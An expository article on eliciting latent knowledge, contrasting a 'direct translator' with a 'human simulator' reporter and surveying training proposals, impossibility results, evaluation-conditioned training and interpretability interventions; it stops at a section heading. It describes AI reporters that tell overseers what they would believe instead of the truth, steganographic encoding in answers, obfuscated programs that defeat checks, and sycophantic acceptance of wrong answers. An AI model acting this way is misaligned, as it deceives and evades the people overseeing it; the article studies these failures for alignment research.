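# Which abstractions a model used for a given answer, and whether it reported its own knowledge or simulated a human

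## What are the direct translator and the human simulator?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. This knowledge is latent when it shapes the system's predictions but does not appear in its answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its best-known example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

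The difficulty comes up in ordinary answers too. A model that says where a thrown ball will land could be using something like the laws of motion, a guess about what most people would say, or a surface pattern, such as which words usually follow "the ball landed". The first two use abstractions, which are variables or concepts that summarise many details and support predictions, such as energy, "the diamond is in the room" or "she believes the box is empty". We can't tell from a correct answer which of the three produced it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which models and people do the same task by different means. Image classifiers rely more than people do on an elephant's hide and less on its shape, and some recognise a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it.

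Christiano and colleagues singled out two of the many possible ways a model could reach an answer. A direct translator puts what the model represents about the world into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer a human would reach from the evidence the human can see. The two give the same answer to most questions but differ when the human's evidence is misleading.

### The vault

Suppose a diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which has a camera and many actuators that can stop a thief if they work in the right combination. Nobody can find the right combinations by hand, so an AI system operates the actuators. The system is built around a predictor, a network that takes in the camera images so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the outcomes in these predicted videos are good, and another model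 is trained to predict their judgements. A search procedure then looks for the action sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest.

The search has a weakness because it selects action sequences by how the predicted video looks. Some sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond that has left the building. The predicted videos can be identical, and then the search has no reason to prefer the first kind of sequence. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may get around any fixed set of sensors, and partly because continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it seems unstable.

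The predictor, however, must contain some information about the theft. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has fixed a picture in front of the lens, its calculation must take the picture into account. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues give informal signs of knowledge rather than a formal definition, but together the signs make a strong case that it is present. Two of the more useful ones are that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking is part of why the predictor forecasts well.

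So they add a reporter, which is a second output (or "head") on the same network. It uses all the computation that works out what is going on to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" If the reporter is honest, people could reject every plan for which the answer is no, without understanding how the thief took the diamond.

Training the reporter requires questions with known answers. In the simplest scheme, a weak AI operates the vault using plans that people can easily follow. People label what happened, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The hope is that it will also answer correctly about plans that nobody can follow, but that depends on what it learned from the labels.

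### Two models of one room

To make the possibilities precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a probability model drawn as a diagram. Each node is a variable, such as whether a theft occurs. An arrow from one node to another means that the probabilities of the second depend on the value of the first, and each node has a table of those probabilities. Multiplying the matching entries from every table gives the probability of one complete combination of values, and the probabilities of all such combinations form the joint distribution. Inference consists of discarding the combinations that conflict with the observed values and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1.

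In the predictor's net, the action sequence is at the top and the two halves of the video, before and after the actions, are at the bottom. The nodes between them can represent anything from the voltage on a wire to the presence of the diamond. The predictor takes the first half of the video and the actions as given, infers the rest, and outputs probabilities for the second half. The human's net has the same videos and actions, but the nodes connecting them represent people, doors, diamonds, and robbers. A human who labels a training example watches both halves, infers the values of those nodes, and uses the ones the question is about to answer it.

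Neither real networks nor people work this neatly. Christiano and colleagues expect a real predictor to be a messy mix of heuristics, correlations, deductions and special-purpose models. They justify the simplification by arguing that a training method meant to work for any predictor must also work in this easy case.

Suppose now that the predictor has no node for "where the diamond is". It has a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that position. The human has a single node with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A simple function can translate between them by searching the positions for the diamond and setting the human's node to the option that covers those coordinates. Because the robber's pack moves, the function must first locate the pack, which it can do from the same grid. When the predictor is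 uncertain, the function runs on each arrangement to which the predictor assigns some probability, and adds up the probabilities of the arrangements that give each option.

Such a function loses information. The human learns that the diamond is in the pack but not where in the pack it is, which is usually fine. The loss can be more serious, as in an example from Christiano's earlier post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The AI models bacteria, which the human has never heard of, so the best available translation is that Alice is "sick", and everything the bacteria do next looks like chance to the human. Even a perfect translator can report only what the human's concepts can express. There is also no general rule for finding the right function, so Christiano and colleagues appeal to the intuition that each net predicts well because it corresponds to reality in some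 way, and that the right translation goes from the predictor's net to reality and from there to the human's net. Nobody would dispute the result for coordinates and diamonds, and the harder cases of ontology mismatch, where the model's concepts don't match human ones, can be left for later.

### The definitions

Both reporters fill in the nodes of the human's net and take the answer from them, but they fill in the nodes differently.

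The direct translator uses everything the predictor has inferred. It computes each human node by applying the appropriate function to the predictor's nodes, so the human's variables hold what the human *should* believe.

The human simulator takes three things from the predictor: the first half of the video, the action sequence, and the predicted second half. It then runs the human's own inference on them, which sets the human's variables to what the human would believe after seeing that video and those actions.

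Christiano's earlier post has both as formulas. Let *s* be a complete history of events as the human conceives of events, *P* the probabilities the human gives to such histories before looking, and *O*(*s*) the video that history *s* would produce. *Answer* turns a question *q* and a probability distribution over the human's histories into words. For a video *ω*, the simulator computes

*HumanAnswer*(*q*, *ω*) = *Answer*(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*)).

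The AI has its own histories *s*′, its own probabilities *P*′ and its own account *O*′ of which history produces which video. Let *c* be the map from the AI's histories to the human's, the general version of the coordinate function. The translator computes

*IntendedAnswer*(*q*, *ω*) = *Answer*(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = *ω*))).

Both formulas start from the same video and end with the same step, which puts the result into words. The first uses the human's model for inference, while the second uses the AI's model and then *c* to translate the result into the terms of the human's model. The simulator doesn't need *c*, which will matter when comparing how easy the two are to learn.

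The simulator does contain an indirect mapping, from a history in the AI's model to the video it would produce, and then to what a human would infer from that video. The post illustrates the difference with two histories, one in which there is a cat in the room and one in which someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The map *c* sends the first to "real cat" and the second to "hack", while the indirect mapping sends both to "real cat". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which came out of a public contest for solutions, makes the same point with the vault. Suppose the diamond is safe in one world, but in another it has been stolen and the camera hacked so that the observations are identical. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds because its answer depends only on the observations, whereas the direct translator can give different answers.

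To define both reporters more precisely than the diamond and camera example allows, Christiano and colleagues also write them as short programs for a toy universe, John Conway's Game of Life. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, whose next state follows from simple rules about how many neighbours are alive. The humans in this universe see only how many cells are alive within large blocks of the grid. From the changing totals they infer objects, such as a type "D" that has size 5 and moves diagonally. The predictor assigns probabilities to complete histories of the cells. To answer whether there is a D at a certain place and time, the direct translator looks up the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D and adds together the probabilities of all histories that contain this pattern at that place and time. The human simulator computes from each history the totals that the humans would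 see, runs the humans' inference on those totals, and reports the probability that the humans would arrive at.

### One theft, two answers

The numbers in this example are invented. In the action sequence being evaluated, the actuators pull a cable and open a hatch for two seconds, for no reason that a person could see. The predictor assigns equal probability to a hundred histories. In 98 of them, a thief enters through the hatch, takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. In the other two, the thief gets scared and leaves the diamond alone. In all hundred, the camera shows what looks like an undisturbed diamond, and so does the predicted video.

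The direct translator checks in each history whether the diamond's coordinates lie inside the vault. They do in two out of a hundred histories, so it answers "no" to "Is the diamond still there?" and gives a 2% probability that it is.

The human simulator takes the predicted video and reasons as the human would. The human thinks a theft has a 1% chance of happening, and that 1% of thefts would leave a convincing video behind. If there is no theft, the video certainly shows the diamond. The probability of "no theft, and this video" is therefore 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and that of "theft, and this video" is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. By Bayes' rule the probability that the diamond is still there is

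0.99 / (0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.9999,

or about 99.99%. The simulator's answer is yes.

The human's arithmetic is correct, and more caution would barely change the result. A human who started out thinking theft as likely as not would still end up about 99% sure that nothing was stolen. To get down to the predictor's 2% after seeing this video, the human would have to start out 99.98% sure of a theft. The human does not know that this particular plan brings about a theft, or that this sort of theft leaves a perfect video. Correcting only the second point, so that the human expects every theft to leave a convincing video, would just bring the human back to the prior of 99%.

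The simulator gives accurate answers whenever the human's beliefs about the situation are correct, and it has no hidden aim to deceive when they are wrong. It also uses the predictor, because it needs the predicted video, but the 98 stolen diamonds play no part in how it calculates its answer.

### Why the labels cannot separate them

In an easier case, also invented, a man pockets the diamond and walks out, all in view of the camera. The predicted video ends on an empty pedestal, and nearly all of the predictor's histories have the diamond outside the vault, so the translator answers that it is gone. The simulator works out what a human would conclude from seeing the empty pedestal. Suppose the chance of theft is 1%, as before, and a faulty camera has a one in ten thousand chance of showing an empty pedestal when the diamond is still on it. The human would then be about 99% sure of a theft,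 so the simulator also answers that the diamond is gone.

The training set consists of cases like this one, because those are the cases that people can label. When the human has enough evidence and interprets it properly, what they would believe is also what they should believe. The probabilities behind the two reporters' answers may differ a little, but both reporters give the labelled answer every time. Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its answers fall short of the labels. Reporters that give the same answers have the same loss, so the labels create no pressure towards either one.

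When the labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator. Suppose the training set includes the theft with the photograph, and the human labelling it reasonably writes "still there". The simulator gave that answer a probability of 99.99%, and the translator gave it 2%. The usual logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the label, so the simulator's loss on this example is about 0.0001 and the translator's is about 3.9. Training would push a translator away from the truth. The Astral Codex Ten essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) makes the same point with a long list of answers that are all true except one. The rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, but "tell what the questioner thinks is the truth" still does.

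Labelling errors favour the human simulator only when they follow from how people see and reason, because the simulator contains a model of exactly that. If a labeller occasionally clicks the wrong button at random, neither reporter can predict it and both incur the same loss. Christiano had made this distinction before the vault example, in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, where he worried about *predictable* errors. He called the honest way of answering the "intended policy" and its rival the "instrumental policy", a somewhat wider notion that covers any model that answers well only because good answers lower its loss. *Eliciting latent knowledge* largely sets labelling errors aside. Christiano and colleagues think that people could make them rare enough, and that the two reporters would still tie under perfect labels.

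### Layers, activations, features and probes

Since the answers do not distinguish the two reporters in training, the obvious next step is to look inside the model. A real model is a neural network rather than a Bayes net with labeled nodes. The network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. A language model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then computes new lists from the previous ones, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The numbers at a given layer and position while the network runs are called activations. A finished model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, but its activations change with the input, so any trace of how it reached a particular answer must be in the activations.

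Individual activations sometimes have a plain meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies of image networks, which found that layers near the input responded to edges and deeper ones to more complex patterns. It also describes how researchers who examined text networks by hand found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. More often, as Sharkey and colleagues note, a single unit responds to several unrelated things. For that reason, researchers mostly look for *directions*. A direction gives each of many activations a fixed weight, and the weighted sum measures how strongly something is present. A feature is a direction or unit that responds to one recognisable concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word "feature" used variously for single neurons,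 directions, the entries of a dictionary that a second network learns, and the components of a circuit, and treats this ambiguity as a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

A probe tests whether a given quantity is present in a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on many inputs where the quantity is known, records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier or regression to recover the quantity from them. If it succeeds on new inputs, the quantity is decodable, though the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of such work between 2016 and 2019, in which researchers tested whether they could recover, for example, grammatical categories or sentence length from a layer.

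A probe trained to detect "the diamond is there" in the vault has the same problem with labels. The network may well contain both a world variable, which represents what is actually the case, and an evidence variable, which represents what the human questioner can see. The two agree in every example that people can label with confidence, so a probe that scores perfectly could be reading either. Christiano and colleagues note that a researcher looking for the diamond might instead find a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that its connections to other neurons could distinguish it from a neuron for the diamond itself, at least in the simple case where one neuron is enough to answer the question.

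"Translator" and "simulator" may not be properties of a whole model. Christiano and colleagues define them as complete reporters to keep the argument clean. But a predictor could use different kinds of models for different situations, which they think is realistic, and its reporter could then translate when the question is about positions and simulate when it is about something people dispute. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives an example. Asked what happens if you break a mirror, a language model answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Asked whether it is *true* that a broken mirror brings bad luck, the same model might reply that this is only a superstition, though the essay's author had not tested this. The weights are the same both times, but the wording differs, and so, presumably, does what the model drew on. An explanation should therefore address a single episode, meaning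 one run of a model on one input that ends in one answer. A finding about the second mirror question need not hold for the first.

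## Can training alone decide which of the two a model becomes?

The direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well, so the labels cannot determine which one gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, will produce. That depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and which functions this kind of network learns easily. Researchers call the resulting lean towards some solutions an inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which of the two gradient descent would find, and they want either an argument that it will find the translator or a training method that ensures it does.

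They look for such a method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training produces a bad reporter. One coherent world is enough to rule out a proposal, even if that world is unlikely, because they want a method that works whatever the network learns. A proposal that loses this game might therefore still work on real models. Christiano put the chance that any method can win at perhaps 50%.

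### Better labels

The two reporters match the training labels equally well because every label comes from a person who saw the same video that the simulator reasons from. One remedy is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then record what really happened as the label. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the label wrong, but a reporter that reasons with human concepts more thoroughly than any human checks all hundred flaws and gets it right. This second reporter can match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

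AI assistants could perhaps teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest and able, but object that the teaching could take too much computation. Gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than anything resembling science needs. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that takes only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, so the labels would reflect only what people could learn within that limit. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people would fit all of the labels.

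They also consider imitative generalization, which searches for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. This fails if the best model has no node for diamonds (a case of ontology mismatch), because people using it could then label little besides the video itself.

### Penalties

If the labels are perfect, even a slight preference for the translator would be enough for training to produce it. A regulariser could create that preference. A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that penalises something other than wrong answers, such as the reporter's size or the amount of computation it does.

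A penalty on complexity should favour the translator only while its map from the predictor's concepts to human ones is simpler than the human's entire model of the world, which the simulator has to contain. The human's model has a fixed size, but the map can grow with the predictor. If the predictor works with physical fields, a translator that counts the people in a room may have to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and from there to solid bodies. At some point the map becomes more complex than the human's model.

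A penalty on computation time has a better chance of favoring the translator. The simulator must run the human's inference to answer even one question, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. The time saved may grow with the size of the predictor. But a translator that has to look at many nodes of a predictor with, say, 10 trillion of them is slow too, and the simulator will be faster if the training questions need only easy human inference. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because neither reporter may be able to answer them. For example, both could fail to decode an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether some clever dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage.

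One could also penalise reporters for relying on results that the predictor works out late. The simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last, "downstream" of everything else. Suppose a robber takes the diamond, puts up a fake screen and leaves, and the screen later rips on camera. The translator can answer "no, it's gone" once the predictor has represented the theft, but the simulator's answer depends on whether people will see the rip, which the predictor works out later. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor then works out what people will believe before it works out whether a theft takes place, so a reporter that uses only the earliest results will say that the diamond is safe.

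The simulator would also work with any predictor that represents videos in the same way, whereas a translator is specific to one predictor. Penalising a model for working with other predictors therefore favours the translator, unless the simulator includes an extra check that makes it output nonsense whenever the predictor isn't the expected one. This check adds little to the simulator's size if the predictor is simple to describe, as when the same few physical laws govern a huge number of atoms.

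Training could also penalise inconsistency between answers. If two worlds are almost the same except that tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other, a reporter that mentions tampering only in the first would look suspicious. But Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the human's consistency checks. The effort this takes depends mostly on the human's model, so it might not increase with the size of the predictor. They consider this argument far from conclusive.

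Most of these counterexamples rely on the fact that the difficulty of simulating a human depends on the human, while the difficulty of translating depends on the predictor. A penalty that favours the translator in a small model may therefore favour the simulator in a large one. This also limits what even a successful experiment on a small model could establish.

### Usefulness to another AI

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in its 2022 contest and gave prizes to 32. One popular idea was to reward a reporter when its answers help another AI, for example one that reads the answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations. A translator's answers carry information about what is happening in the vault, much of which a simulator's answers leave out. Rewarding answers just for differing between worlds with identical observations would fail, because the reporter could vary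 its answers at random. Random variation should be less useful to an AI with limited computing power.

Answers can be useful without being true. A reporter could encode the predictor's state in its choice of words, or in made-up answers to questions people cannot check. This is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Contestants responded by stripping out differences in wording and requiring answers to be consistent with each other. That makes the code harder to devise, but the video always leaves some facts undetermined. Where tampering is possible, several stories fit what people see, and the reporter can send its signal through the story it chooses, including whether it mentions tampering at all. The organisers regarded this as a substantial extra assumption about the world, and gave prizes to proposals that could be defeated only under this assumption.

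A related proposal penalised reporters that are useful for predicting people. A human simulator contains a model of a human, so it should be easy to adapt it to predict other things that people do or say. The counterexample is an obfuscated reporter, a human simulator whose program is so scrambled that nobody can reuse its parts. Cryptographers widely consider very strong forms of such scrambling plausible, and much weaker forms would be enough to pass the tests that contestants suggested. If simulating is much simpler than translating, the simulator may still be simpler after scrambling. It is unclear whether gradient descent would find such a program, but the penalty would push it in that direction.

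### A proof about feedback

The builder and breaker can only deal with one proposal at a time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to prove results about a whole class of training strategies. These diagrams are Bayes nets in which some nodes stand for decisions, such as the AI's answer, or for utilities, such as the reward for that answer in training. An arrow into a decision means that whoever makes the decision knows the value of the node the arrow comes from.

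A variable is observable for a decision if an arrow leads directly from the variable to the decision, and latent otherwise. Suppose an AI answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. The readings are observable and the sunshine is latent, although the AI may infer it from the readings. If the developers have only the same readings, their reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to utility. In ELK, the variables that matter are those latent for the questioner. The AI may know more about these variables because it receives more data or understands the same data better. For instance, a drone and its operator may both receive the raw output of a laser scanner, but only the drone can turn it into shapes and distances.

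Friedl and colleagues then separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer about a variable *Y* is truthful if it gives the actual value of *Y*. It is honest if it gives the value that the AI itself considers most likely. Writing *P*′ for the AI's probabilities and *o* for what it observes, the answer *y* is honest when

*P*′(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *P*′(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*.

A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is false. But Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that honest answers and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable AI whose observations determine the right answer. Rewarding true answers may still not be enough to make such an AI honest, because an evaluator has to decide which answers are true, and the evaluator has latent variables too.

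Their example is an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's verdicts. If the AI answers *D* and the engineer's best guess is *E*, the reward is 1 when *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise. An AI that always answers with the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*. It is a human simulator if the evaluator is a human rather than another model or an automated test.

Theorem 5.1 applies if the engineer makes *learnable* mistakes, meaning that for some code in the training set, the AI's best guess about the engineer's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Call an AI "robustly capable" if it gives the answers with the highest expected reward in every training situation. If the engineer's mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable AI is a dishonest evaluation simulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer tends to overlook loops that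 run one step too far. When the AI sees such a loop, it is 97% sure that the code is broken and 90% sure that the engineer will pass it. Answering "correct" then has an expected reward of 0.9, and answering "incorrect" has 0.1, so the optimal AI answers "correct" about code it believes is broken. Occasional random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, would not have this effect.

The theorem applies less strongly to an AI that falls slightly short of the highest possible reward. Christiano and colleagues expect that if inductive bias favoured the translator and 10,000 examples were enough to learn it, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. Developers might also find the few examples that push hardest towards the simulator and check or discard them. The proof establishes dishonesty only about the code that the engineer gets wrong. If the engineer is right about all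 the other training examples, an AI that copies the engineer's blind spot for loops and is honest about everything else earns just as much reward in training.

In Theorem 5.2, the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for instance on code in which an adversary has hidden a subtle flaw. The proof compares an AI whose goal is to give the true answer with one whose goal is to give the engineer's answer. Both get full reward in training, where the two answers are the same, but the second AI passes the adversary's flawed program, as the engineer would. A training strategy that is indifferent between AIs that are robustly capable in training may therefore produce the evaluation simulator.

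Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Once we assume this, it is a short step to the conclusion that it could produce the simulator. The theorem adds a precise condition under which feedback fails to rule the simulator out, namely that the evaluator errs somewhere outside the training data, as any human does. It does not give the probability of getting the simulator. If developers had good evidence that a certain kind of network leans towards honest translation, training it on labels alone would no longer be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply. The paper's abstract claims more broadly that *no* strategy based on feedback about behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty, which requires the further premise that developers never have such evidence.

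The theorem also doesn't cover a strategy with a regulariser that reliably separates the two reporters, although each regulariser above has its own counterexample. It doesn't rule out strategies that inspect the AI's internals and reward it based on what they find, either. For future work, Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which are tools for working out what happens inside a network.

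Two other restrictions on the proof matter less. It assumes that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and it covers only questions about the value of a variable, which the AI answers with a single best guess. An AI should be easier to question if it shares all its concepts with people, so dropping the first assumption is unlikely to make feedback work.

### Describing the evaluator in the prompt

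Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that evaluators are fallible and try to influence how a model generalises from the evaluators' feedback. They add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. If the model has learned how the rewarded answers vary with the description, it may extrapolate to the answers that the better evaluator would reward.

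In one experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on slanted political writing from four standpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each text labelled by standpoint. They then tested the model with the label "unbiased", which it had not seen in training, on 1,350 new pairs of prompts that approached a topic from opposite sides. A second model judged 64.8% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same texts without labels and 49.4% for one trained with the labels shuffled. The original Llama scored 82.0% before this fine-tuning, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicative only, partly because the judge belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the training texts.

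The other experiment concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, had to tell users whether their answers to one-digit additions were right. If an answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for rejecting it and *s* for accepting it, where *s* represented the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, which the label expressed as a suggestibility of 33% to 100%. In the test, the label was set to 0%. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. These are averages over nine runs that differed only in their random seed. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in three it remained sycophantic.

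The reward rule makes this test easier than it looks. Whenever *s* was below 1, which was about half the time, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it. The model had therefore trained with many evaluators who rewarded the truth, and the 0% label only continued the trend. Without labels, accepting and rejecting wrong answers earned the same reward on average, so there was little pressure on the comparison model to change. Neither experiment involved facts that the evaluator could not check, which are what make ELK hard.

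Theorem 5.1 applies to the training stage but does no harm there. A model that maximises reward under the label of a highly suggestible evaluator will accept wrong sums, but the method is designed to confine this behaviour to that label. The risk comes from the label that people use after training. The model could have learned to give the answers that the described evaluator would reward, even if no such evaluator exists. Or it could have learned to use the label as a clue to which of the real training evaluators is at work. Both policies earn full reward in training, but they can give different answers when the label describes an ideal evaluator. Friedl and colleagues prove a more general lemma behind Theorem 5.2, which covers this case and shows that a strategy that is indifferent between the two policies may produce the wrong one.

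The same worry came up in the 2022 contest, where some entrants proposed training a model on a numbered series of increasingly careful evaluators, then asking it to answer as one with a very high number. The Alignment Research Center objected that a model might behave badly for any number that training could never have produced. Harris and colleagues consider whether a model would discount an implausible label. They expect it to take the label at face value to some extent, but are uncertain. Their results are some evidence for this on tasks where the model could already work out the right answer and the evaluator could too. In the vault, the label would have to describe someone who knows about the photograph in front of the lens, and no training example could show how that person's verdicts differ from those of a careful human who doesn't know about it.

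## What does it mean for a model to use an abstraction in one answer?

We can't tell from labels alone whether a model translates or simulates, so we need evidence from inside the network. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a model's activations that tracks energy, and the model correctly predicts where a pendulum will be. "The model used energy" could then mean that energy can be decoded from the activations, that the model's outputs depend on it on average, that this particular answer depended on it, or that the model treats energy as a general concept that it can apply to new cases. These claims need different evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, in which about half the claims could be read as stronger than their methods support.

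### Four claims and their evidence

A successful probe shows that a quantity can be decoded from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately at the positions that cover the objects, but swapping the activations there did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations at those positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count.

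To show that a model's output depends on an abstraction on average, a researcher must change the abstraction's value inside the network and measure the effect over many inputs. The result of this intervention applies only to the output measured. For example, an exploratory test in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped the full activations at layer 20 of the language model Qwen3.5-4B while it was reasoning in writing before its answer. The swap strongly influenced which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

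To test whether a model used an abstraction in a single answer, a researcher has to rerun the same episode with a different value in the network and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can rerun a car crash on a drier road, but researchers have complete control over the values in a network. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, counts this control as a reason to keep using this kind of test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* is more cautious, because "the answer would have been different without this component" has no definite meaning until one specifies what else stays fixed.

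A general concept also has to work outside the examples in which the researcher found it. If a direction represents energy for small swings of a pendulum, it should represent energy for large ones too. Changing it should alter predictions that depend on energy, such as how high the pendulum will rise, without affecting unrelated ones. For models that predict many steps ahead, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should change the whole later trajectory as the researcher intended, and that random edits should not have the same effect.

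### Swapping a value between episodes

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example of an intervention. A tiny network computes a logical function of two inputs, and a positive output means "true". On the input (0, 1), its two hidden units have the values −0.34 and 0.94 and the output is −1.2, so the answer is "false". Setting the first unit to 1.34 and recomputing the output gives 0.48, which means "true". A logical model of the same task has an intermediate variable, and setting it to "true" on the same input also makes the answer "true". The hidden unit therefore behaves like the logical variable in this case.

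An interchange intervention, which goes back to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), takes the new value from a second episode, the donor. Let *s* be the original input, *s*′ the donor's input and *h* the activations at some layer. Let *u* be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, so that *u* · *h* is the position of the activations along that direction. The new activations are

*k* = *h*(*s*) + (*u* · *h*(*s*′) − *u* · *h*(*s*)) *u*.

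The remaining layers then run on *k*, and the researcher compares the new output with the original. As an example with invented numbers, suppose *u* is (0.6, 0.8), the original activations are (1, 2) and the donor's are (3, 4). The original activations' position along *u* is 2.2 and the donor's is 5, so the swap adds 2.8 times *u* to the original activations, which gives (2.68, 4.24). The result has the donor's position along *u*, and its component at right angles to *u* is unchanged from the original.

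To test a hypothesis about how a model works, researchers write it as a causal model with named variables, then do many swaps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how well the hypothesis fits by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. A high score isn't conclusive if the researcher could choose a very complicated correspondence between variables and activations. Sutter and colleagues showed that sufficiently flexible correspondences can match any network to any algorithm, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts.

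### Energy in a model of a pendulum

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, used interchange interventions to ask whether networks that predict motion use conserved quantities, which stay constant as a system moves. Their main example is a small network that receives a pendulum's angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω* and predicts both a moment later. The pendulum's energy is

*E* = ½*ω*² − *g* cos *θ*,

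where *g* is the strength of gravity. A linear probe recovered it from the hidden layer with an *R*² of 1.00, meaning that the probe's readings accounted for practically all of the variation in energy.

Liao and Cao then swapped the energy component between many pairs of episodes. For each pair, they recorded the change in one number taken from the prediction and the difference in energy between donor and original. The transfer correlation is the correlation between these two quantities. It is close to 1 if the output follows the donor's energy, and close to 0 if there is no linear relationship. It was −0.01 for the prediction of the next state.

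They ran two controls. One swapped along a random direction instead of the energy direction, to measure how much any such edit disturbs the output. The other fitted the probe to shuffled labels, so each state was paired with another state's energy. A result counted only if both controls gave a transfer correlation near zero, and both did.

Liao and Cao also used the same activations to predict a quantity that depends on energy, the largest angle the pendulum reaches. For this target, the transfer correlation was +0.97, and the output changed 25 times as steeply with the donor's energy as it did for a random direction. They conclude that the model represents energy without using it to predict the next state. This is physically plausible because the angle and velocity already determine the next state. They found similar results for Poseidon-B, a fluid model with 158 million parameters trained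 by others. On 512 flows, the probe recovered kinetic energy with an *R*² of 0.92. The transfer correlation was +0.06 for the model's own prediction and +0.85 for a readout of energy.

In a last experiment, Liao and Cao tested whether a model's use of a quantity matters for its accuracy outside the training range. Twelve models learned a task that they could also solve with a cue that stops working in new conditions. Probes recovered the relevant quantity with an *R*² of 1.00 in all twelve, yet six of the models failed in the new conditions. Liao and Cao defined the deployment gap as the transfer correlation for the readout of the relevant quantity minus the one for the model's own output. The gap averaged about −0.13 in the models that failed, whose accuracy was 0.14, and +0.66 in the others, whose accuracy was 1.00. Across all models, it correlated with accuracy at *r* = +0.97.

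### What the pendulum result supports

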